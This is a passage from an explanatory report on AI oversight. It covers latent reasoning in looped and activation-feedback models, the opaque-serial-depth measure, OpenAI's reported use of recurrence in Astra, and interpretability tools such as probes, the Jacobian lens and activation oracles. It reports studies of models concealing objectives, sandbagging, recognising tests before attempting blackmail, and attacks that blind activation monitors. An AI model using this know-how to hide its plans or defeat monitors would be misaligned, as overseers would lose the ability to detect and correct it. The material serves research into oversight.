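| Method | School maths | Logic puzzles |
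|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| No reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's gradual training, with filler tokens instead of activations | 24.1% | 96.6% |

Coconut improved maths performance about two-thirds as much as written reasoning did, using a third as many tokens. It seems to have done far better than written reasoning on the logic puzzles, but meaningless filler tokens did almost as well, so most of that gain must have come from the gradual training rather than the fed-back activations.

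Coconut could also consider several next steps at once. In one puzzle, when Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to text after one latent step, it spread its probability over several possible next steps, the highest at 0.33. After two latent steps, it gave 0.87 to a step on a different branch. A model that wrote out its reasoning would have had to choose one branch at the start.

### Repeating layers before writing

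The other way around the bottleneck is to do more computation before producing each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a model with eight layers. Two take in the text, four process it, and two produce the next token. The model runs the middle four repeatedly, each time on their previous output and the original input. With 32 repetitions, a pass is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep.

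This design is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. The researchers varied the number of repetitions at random during training so that users could later choose how many to run for each token. Their model had 3.5 billion weights and trained on 800 billion tokens. More repetitions improved its scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, up to the computation used by a model with 50 billion weights.

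*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports a maximum of 50 loops in that work and describes the drawbacks of looping. Each loop adds a full run through the repeated layers, so users wait longer. Standard software also stores separate activations for every loop, so the model needs more memory.

A looped model still writes a token after each pass, so a monitor has some text to read. Looping also doesn't have to make a model deeper. A developer could replace 120 different layers with 60 layers that each run twice, which would keep the same depth while storing about half as many weights.

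### How large these systems have become

Wang and colleagues tested fed-back activations at a much larger scale than Coconut. Their model has a billion weights and was trained on up to 400 billion tokens. It writes a token after every pass, like an ordinary model, but also feeds its final activations into the next pass, which adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

After further training to follow instructions, the best version solved 73.1% of the school maths problems, compared with 68.4% for an ordinary model trained on the same 400 billion tokens and 70.1% for one trained on a trillion. But the best version took about 1.5 times as much computation to train as an ordinary model on the same text, so part of its advantage comes from the extra computation. Before the instruction training, a version trained on 200 billion tokens often wrote shorter reasoning when it used the feedback,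 as one would expect if it kept some of its working in its activations. The effect was weaker afterwards, perhaps because the model had practised on examples of fully written reasoning.

Published experiments with looping have also mostly used small models. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) tests designs with up to about 1.7 billion weights. One reason for the small scale is the computation required. *Loop the Loopies!* (July 2026) explains that looping a model *N* times during training multiplies the computation by about *N*, and that a developer could use that computation for a larger ordinary model instead. It concludes that earlier looped models had not shown a clear path to flagship models with a trillion weights.

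Larger systems have begun to appear. *LoopTitan* (2026) cites a report whose title describes GLM-5.4, from a family of large Chinese models, as "our first loop transformer". The title does not give the model's size or the number of times it loops. Google's DiffusionGemma, whose ordinary counterpart has 26 billion weights, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over a series of steps, passing both the draft and activations from one step to the next.

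### Measuring how much a model can do without writing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out between points that people can read. A hypothetical model with 60 layers can illustrate the idea if each layer counts as one step.

| What the model does before writing a token | Calculation | Longest run of unwritten steps |
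|---|---|---|
| Runs its layers once | 60 | 60 |
| Repeats 40 of its layers eight times | 20 + 40 × 8 | 340 |
| Feeds its activations back, for 1,000 passes in all | 60 × 1,000 | 60,000 |

The ordinary version could also carry out 60,000 steps by writing 1,000 tokens, but people would then have a token to read after every 60 steps.

The actual measure counts elementary operations, because engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer. Multiplying two numbers counts as one step, and adding *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the size of the circuit, because otherwise a huge table listing the output for every input could make any network look shallow.

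Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so researchers calculate upper limits on its depth. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the limit is 11,662 steps at the longest input it accepts. Doubling the input length adds only 20 steps.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines readable output more strictly. A model's output counts as readable only if three conditions hold. The model must have first learned to produce that output by imitating material people understand, such as text or code. Developers must not have added new kinds of output, such as raw activations or invented tokens. They must also not have changed the model so that it treats its words as some other kind of data.

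For a standard transformer, the Redwood depth is approximately:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of activations each layer passes on per token, *S* is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the invented model has 8,192 activations per token and is handling 131,072 tokens, its depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Looping 40 of its layers eight times would raise this to about 29,000, and running 1,000 passes on fed-back activations would raise it to about 5.2 million. Among open-weight models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

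Sheffield and colleagues point out that the 2025 paper on recurrent depth also proposed a small design change that would let different loops share stored activations. An early loop on one token could then use what a late loop had computed on the previous token, so the unwritten chain of reasoning would continue from token to token and grow longer with the text.

Developers can calculate the depth from a model's design before they train it, so they could use depth to decide whether to build the model at all. They can test monitorability only once they have a model.

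### What depth leaves out

Depth limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but it does not predict what the model will use that reasoning for. A model with 60,000 unwritten steps might use them all for arithmetic. High depth removes one obstacle to secret planning, but researchers need other evidence to tell whether a model has any tendency to scheme.

Under the Redwood measure, a model's depth also stays the same if training gradually turns its chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues defined depth this way so that people could determine it before training a model. Schmidt's agents could therefore develop a private language out of ordinary tokens without increasing their depth. If they sent each other activations instead, their depth would depend on the longest chain of such messages.

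A model's depth can be misleading even when it is calculated correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, has an unusually high depth because it does long sequences of calculations that each take very little compute. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition of depth.

The result depends most on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of its ordinary counterpart if people cannot interpret the activations it passes between steps, but only 1.1 times if they can.

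### What is known about Astra

In September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. The claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Kahn (2026) stated the claim as fact in the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* and added that the looping affected only part of the model.

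OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would confirm that it used some. Pachocki promised more details later. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

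If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from the hypothetical model that runs 1,000 passes between tokens. But comparing Astra with GPT-4 may understate the recent increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that the models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, which would make Astra two or three times as deep as its predecessors. If GPT-4's depth were 100, for instance, Astra's could be 200 and its predecessor's 67. They add that even a doubling would equal years of normal growth.

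Greater depth could help explain why Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, though Redwood said in November that the cause was still unclear. In a study that month, OpenAI also attributed the difficulty to better text prediction, which can improve without extra layers. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know how many loops there are, which layers they involve and how OpenAI measures depth.

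Some researchers reacted to the first report with alarm. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood measure, said that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

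Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow what their models were doing. This worry largely remains even if layers are looped only twice, because a developer that has learned to do that can try eight times next. GLM-5.4 also uses looping, though its makers may have chosen it before anyone reported on Astra.

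### Whether anyone can read latent reasoning

Researchers sometimes call latent reasoning "neuralese", and some fear that it would end human oversight. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that most of the activations involved may have no short, accurate translation into ordinary language. Models benefit from passing on activations because activations carry information that tokens lose, so converting them into tokens may lose that same information.

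Training a translator is difficult because nobody has a set of activations paired with correct translations. One substitute is to train it to guess what prompted the activations. But if a user asks for secure code, one model might plan to write it while another plans to deceive the user. The translator could render both plans as "Please write me secure code", since the same request prompted both.

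Some evidence suggests that people can decode latent reasoning. When Hao and colleagues converted Coconut's first latent step into tokens, they often found numbers that belonged to the calculation, like the 29 in the train problem. But the model was small, the problems were easy, and its training had started from written solutions. The training also gave the model no incentive to hide its reasoning.

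DiffusionGemma is a harder test. According to Sheffield and colleagues, Google DeepMind's researchers argue that they can often understand what the model's activations represent. The Redwood team doubts that interpreting activations can fully replace reading a written chain of thought, and predicts that it will work less well on larger models. That prediction is plausible, but the team did not test it.

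Investigators may be able to recover a model's activations after an incident. Wang and colleagues reconstructed their model's stored activations using only the text it had written. Three passes over the text recovered them with an error of about 1.2%, and the reconstructed activations produced the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. They tested only four answers to maths problems, averaging 420 tokens. Investigators would still have to interpret the activations they recovered.

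Latent reasoning would therefore weaken oversight but not end it. If the hospital's agent reasoned entirely in its activations, software could still monitor its commands and hold a deletion for approval. But the hospital would lose the written plan that might have warned it several steps earlier. To recover that warning, it would have to find signs of the plan in the activations, and nobody has shown that this works reliably for a large model that conceals its plans.

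## Reading a network's internal activity

If the hospital's agent stopped writing down its plans, its engineers could still record its activations. One layer might produce 5,000 unlabeled numbers for every token. Researchers have several methods for interpreting these numbers, and each tends to fail in a different way.

### Training a probe to raise an alarm

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input and gives a single probability as its output. The engineers might want the probability that the agent is about to delete backups. They would record its activations in cases where it went on to delete some and in cases where it didn't, and an automatic procedure would find the weights that best separate the two groups. The formula is:

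*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* introduces the method with an imaginary AI of three neurons and calls it "the dumbest possible technique." Suppose training on such an AI gave weights of 1.5, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −2. Activations of 2, 0 and 1 would then give a total of 1.5, which σ converts to 82%. Activations of 0, 2 and 1 would give −3.5, which σ converts to 3%.

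Simple probes can work surprisingly well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, and set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat would trigger it. At that setting, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. This is about as accurate as the hypothetical hospital monitor that raised 10,000 false alarms a week, and the researchers did not consider the probes a robust defence.

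A probe learns whatever separates its examples, which may not be what its builders intended. If the agent in the recordings deleted backups only when a disk was nearly full, the probe might learn to detect full disks. More varied examples would help, but somebody has to label them, and nobody has a collection of real cases in which a capable model secretly schemed. So researchers mostly use models they have told to lie, and the internal activity of a model that lies without being told to might differ.

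### Breaking activations into features

A probe also finds only what its builders thought to look for. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to get an inventory without labels. It is a second neural network that takes the activations as input and rewrites them as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number that isn't zero gives the strength of one feature, which might stand for Texas or for a bug in a program. The autoencoder computes the features *f*, then uses them to rebuild the activations as *ĥ*:

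*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ*fᵢ*

The first part is the squared error between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. The second is a penalty for each active feature, equal to λ times the feature's strength. If λ is 0.1, a feature of strength 3 adds 0.3, so using it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.3. With a well-chosen λ, 5,000 activations might be represented by 50 active features out of a possible 100,000. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and work out what it seems to represent.

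The features a sparse autoencoder finds may depend as much on the autoencoder as on the model. Even when a network has random weights and has learned nothing, a sparse autoencoder trained on it can produce features that score well on common measures of quality. Different teams have also produced different maps of features, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Simpler tools often do better than sparse autoencoders at practical jobs. In *Methodological disaster zone*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts recalls that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering it with them. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025, after ordinary probes proved better at detecting harmful requests.

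### Tracing an answer back through its steps

Researchers can draw an attribution graph to find out how a model used its features, since knowing which ones are active does not show this. Each graph covers one prompt and the model's answer. It shows the features that led to the answer, with arrows for how strongly each one raised or lowered the next. To calculate those influences, researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute made of features and then work backwards from the answer.

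*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model wrote "Austin". "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to activate features that promote saying "Austin". "Dallas" also contributed directly to the answer, so the model seemed to work out the state and use a shortcut at the same time.

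The graph was still only a hypothesis about the model, because it described the substitute. The researchers tested it with an intervention, changing features in the running model to see whether the answer changed as predicted. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model wrote "Sacramento".

Every such graph includes some points that stand for activity the features failed to capture, and nobody can trace the arrows back past them. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, though that may be what somebody wants explained. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so a reader who has seen only those will overestimate how often the method works.

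Some of the gaps may come from the autoencoder-like substitute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons, the individual units inside its layers, describe its activity about as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. They used this result to trace circuits directly through the neurons.

Interventions also have pitfalls. If researchers push activations to values the model would never produce by itself, they may learn little from its strange behaviour about how it normally works. A change that has no effect can also mislead them, since another part of the network may have compensated for it.

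### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a way to turn activations directly into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, both for the current token and for later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a grid of numbers, *J*, for each layer. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

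scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own last step for turning activations into token scores, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1. The highest-scoring words are those that, on average across many contexts, the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a problem much like the one about the train, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49 without writing any steps. The lens showed nothing relevant in the first third of the network. The number 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through, followed by 42 at about 79% and 49 only in the last few layers. Separate interventions confirmed that the model used these values at those depths. An engineer could reasonably hope to find 29, 38 and 67 in the same way.

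The researchers also changed these intermediate steps. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" and left the rest of the activations alone, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

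Exchanging the animals had to happen earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first. This counts against another possible explanation, that the pattern for "spider" already contains a bit of "8".

The part of the activations that the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of their variation, but this doesn't mean the other 90% is full of hidden thoughts. In a test with 90 questions, swapping only the readable part of an intermediate step changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping only the rest did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the readable part.

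Still, the lens misses some important processing. The researchers showed a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues think well-practised tasks can bypass the part of the network's activity that the lens can read, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might too. If the hospital's agent had cleared old backups thousands of times in training, it might delete the wrong ones without anything showing up in the lens.

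The lens has nevertheless revealed something an ordinary test missed. In one well-known scenario, a model reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and also plans to shut the model down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. By the rule of three, that would put its true rate below about 1.7%. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed those words and similar ones, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

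Suppressing a model's sense that something is fake may affect its judgement in other ways, so a real company would not necessarily see the 7% rate. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. But the result gives the hospital's engineers a reason to distrust a clean test record, and they could not have found that reason by counting outcomes.

Others can check the method, at least on models whose weights are public. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one.

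### Searching for a flaw that somebody has planted

Researchers who already know what is wrong with a model may see it in almost any readout. In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) organised such a game at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model that the automatic graders used in training have 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit these biases while concealing that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model and for its cause. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found the hidden aim, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, manipulative prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only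 converse with the model and did not find the aim.

This is weaker evidence for reading activations than it may seem. The successful teams also had documents that described the biases outright, so they might have done as well without looking inside the model. And if exactly one of four equally capable teams fails, there is a 25% chance it will be the one with the least access.

Gurnee and colleagues later tried their lens on the same model. "Reward" and "bias" kept appearing among the lens's top 25 words, even when the request was to multiply 17 by 23, and neither appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. However, the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list that also included "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

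*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder task. A red team altered five models, training some to do badly on purpose under certain conditions, and a blue team could not reliably tell which ones. Tests of the models' outputs failed because some of the altered models imitated a weaker model well. Probes and other internal methods were more promising, but the red team's training could interfere with them.

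The blue team had more success by training the models a little further. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of models that were holding back. It sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, using 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator examined them with different sets of tools. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools for questioning the models from outside. Several tools that had worked well on their own helped the investigator little, perhaps because it could not tell which of their findings mattered.

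A developer has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, which these auditors mostly lacked. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours such as backdoors. A hospital could ask its supplier to make this comparison, but it would miss any flaws that both copies share.

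### Whether most neurons have one meaning

Researchers took up sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could interpret the neurons' activity.

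In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that this was a misreading, which he had helped to spread. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Another neuron, in a language model, at first responded only to the letters "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. A person who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the two unrelated.

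Cammarata's main evidence about language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model. A neuron in this model can output a positive or negative value, and he counts each direction, or pole, separately.

| Share of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Cammarata's estimate |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

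Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That was in an older model, GPT-2 XL, so Zvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, far too little to explain the rise. A change of standard could explain more of it, because the 2023 project did not measure whether neurons had one main meaning.

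Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Nanda thinks Cammarata draws the line too loosely, and several of the examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning. He told readers that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reported.

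Cammarata also has a financial interest, since he works for Goodfire, an interpretability company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks about buying or working with the company. That is a reason to want replication, but not to dismiss him.

In November, his colleagues published more systematic tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass, and the model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

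A description can also substitute for the neuron. The researchers switched a neuron off, replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, and repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. This is better evidence than a person's feeling that a neuron makes sense. But random text is easy to tell apart from passages that strongly activate a neuron, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

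Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that researchers had been focusing on what activates a neuron when they should have been looking at what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

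Together, the November results make it hard to argue that neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures. They are less direct evidence of whether anyone could spot a dangerous plan. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a representation of socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Both labels would be correct without being alarming. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs and far more groups of three.

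The average results don't rule this out either. If switching off weak activations makes a model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, those activations matter little for most text, but they could still matter on the rare occasion when the hospital's agent would delete the backups.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in May 2025, Nanda argued that researchers were unlikely to develop tools that could show with high confidence that a very capable system was not deceiving them. Many people had hoped interpretability would provide this assurance, and his argument attracted attention because he leads an interpretability team.

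The main difficulty in reading a network's internal activity is proving that it contains no deceptive plan. Finding a plan is definite evidence, but an investigator who finds nothing may have looked at the wrong layer, or used features that don't explain the part of the activity containing the plan. Better tools would shrink the unexplained part, but nobody knows how small it has to be, because a plan might take up only a little of the activity. Researchers can't easily measure how often their tools miss deception, since they lack real examples to test them on. A more capable system might also learn to think in ways that the tools don't capture.

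Nanda thought tests of behaviour had fundamental limits as well, so he did not conclude that people should rely on them instead. He wanted interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards. He thinks similarly about written reasoning, which he called convenient but "very fragile" in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin.

On this view, reading activations only has to catch some of what the other safeguards miss. Suppose the hospital's monitor of written reasoning misses 40% of harmful plans and a probe misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 20% of harmful plans get past both. But the figure stays at 40% if the probe catches only plans that the monitor also catches.

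There is good reason to expect some independence, because a model that has learned to leave a plan out of its chain of thought may still rely on the plan. If it does, the plan must exist somewhere in its activations while the model carries it out.

But an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the two are less separate than one might like. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with thoughtful paragraphs about honesty. It became more honest, even though they never trained its behaviour on the tasks themselves. On a test in which a model must report on work that included an invented software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the lens.

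That is a promising way to improve a model, but it also shows that training a model to speak differently can change what the lens finds inside it. A developer who trained a model to sound innocent might therefore get innocent readings from the lens without removing the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

### What a rule based on internal evidence would need

A regulator might require that agents like the hospital's stay switched off until an examination of their internal activity finds no harmful aim. To enforce that rule, it would need to know how much of the relevant activity the examination covers.

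Nobody can currently say what share of a model's dangerous plans an examiner would find. Researchers can only say what share of neurons have a description, or how much of the variation in activations they can read with a lens. An examiner might understand 97% of a model's neurons and still miss a dangerous plan that depends on the other 3%.

Error rates are better established, at least for probes. A regulator could require a probe with measured rates of false alarms and misses on a standard set of cases, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for theirs. Their rates were measured on lies that researchers arranged. If a model began concealing something on its own, the false alarm rate might carry over reasonably well, because ordinary chat is easy to collect, but the miss rate might not.

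The examination would also have to work when something is trying to defeat it, and the evidence on this is discouraging. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model give harmful answers while its activations looked normal. They could often cut a monitor's detection rate for these attacks from 100% to 0% and still get the model to comply 90% of the time. On a harder task, writing database queries, hiding the activity made the model perform worse, so a model may not always be able to disguise its activations without losing performance.

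Those attackers could repeatedly adjust their inputs while observing the monitor. An agent that has never trained against a probe lacks that advantage, so developers should avoid rewarding a model for not triggering its probes, just as they should avoid penalising it for what it writes in its chain of thought.

A regulator could already require developers to run probes for specified kinds of harm, publish the probes' error rates and keep the probes out of training. That would give a hospital some chance of a warning before its agent deleted anything. If the regulator instead required evidence that the agent had no hidden aim at all, it would keep every large model out of use, because nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence.

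## Using AI systems to explain other AI systems

The hospital's engineers can't read 5,000 activations for every token, but another AI model might translate them into an English statement that the agent is about to delete the backups. Supporters of this approach claim that people can oversee a system they can't follow unaided if other AI systems break its reasoning into parts small enough to check.

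The claim depends on whether engineers can check the parts themselves. If they can, they don't have to trust the AI system that explains the other one. Otherwise, it is a second system they don't understand.

### Describing a neuron and testing the description

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues described the project, which Cammarata later revisited, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what seemed to activate it. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

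An invented neuron that responds to London railway stations shows how the scoring works.

| | From | Paddington | to | Euston | today | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "London stations" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "capitalised words" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.66 |

The second description is wrong but still scores 0.66, because this sentence contains few capitalised words that aren't stations. A sentence about Napoleon would expose the error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label may perform well on one set of text but fail on another.

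Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested the most confident descriptions and found high error rates. Interventions on the neurons showed little or no sign that they played the roles described.

Newer systems look for counterexamples to their own explanations. In 2024, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT built MAIA, an agent that studies image models. It guesses what a neuron detects, creates or edits pictures to test the guess, and revises it. MAIA's descriptions predicted neurons' behaviour about as well as human experts' descriptions did. In 2026, AI agents used by Tigges and colleagues described neurons much better than GPT-4 had in 2023, although the two projects used different models and measures.

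Even with perfect descriptions, the hospital would have hundreds of thousands of labels but no statement of what the agent is planning. Its engineers would rather ask about the plan directly.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by training copies of the models they wanted to study.

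The hospital's engineers would run the agent on a case and record its activations at one layer. They would then give the oracle the layer's number, a row of question marks, and a question such as "Is the agent about to delete data it should keep?" The question marks are placeholders. As the oracle processes them, software adds one recorded activation vector, meaning the list of activations for one token, to the oracle's own activations at each placeholder:

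*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's list of activations, *v* is the recorded list, and the double bars mean the length of a list treated as an arrow. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* so that neither dominates. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In each example, an oracle had to answer a question about instructions a model had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a film review was positive, or give the words just before or after the recorded activations. For a model with 8 billion weights, training took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

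They then tried the oracles on models with planted secrets. Twenty of these models would give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle did only slightly better than the earlier methods, 59% against 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than the crude trick of writing the beginning of a confession, such as "The secret is", and letting the model finish it, which needed no access to activations.

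An oracle might succeed just by reconstructing the text the other model was reading. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. The oracles for open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Because the text contained only a name, the oracles must have got some of this information from the activations.

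The hospital would have trouble using such an oracle, because the oracle often guesses wrong and rarely indicates when it is unsure. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check. For example, the answer "The agent is performing a maintenance task" would be true whether or not the agent was about to delete the backups. One remedy is to ask the oracle several times and keep only answers that mostly agree, but this doesn't help when the oracle makes the same mistake every time.

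The wording of a question can also bias the answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then swapped the options and averaged the results in case the oracle favoured the last one. Newer oracles also receive more information. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads activations from every layer of a 27-billion-weight model.

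### Translating activations into text and back

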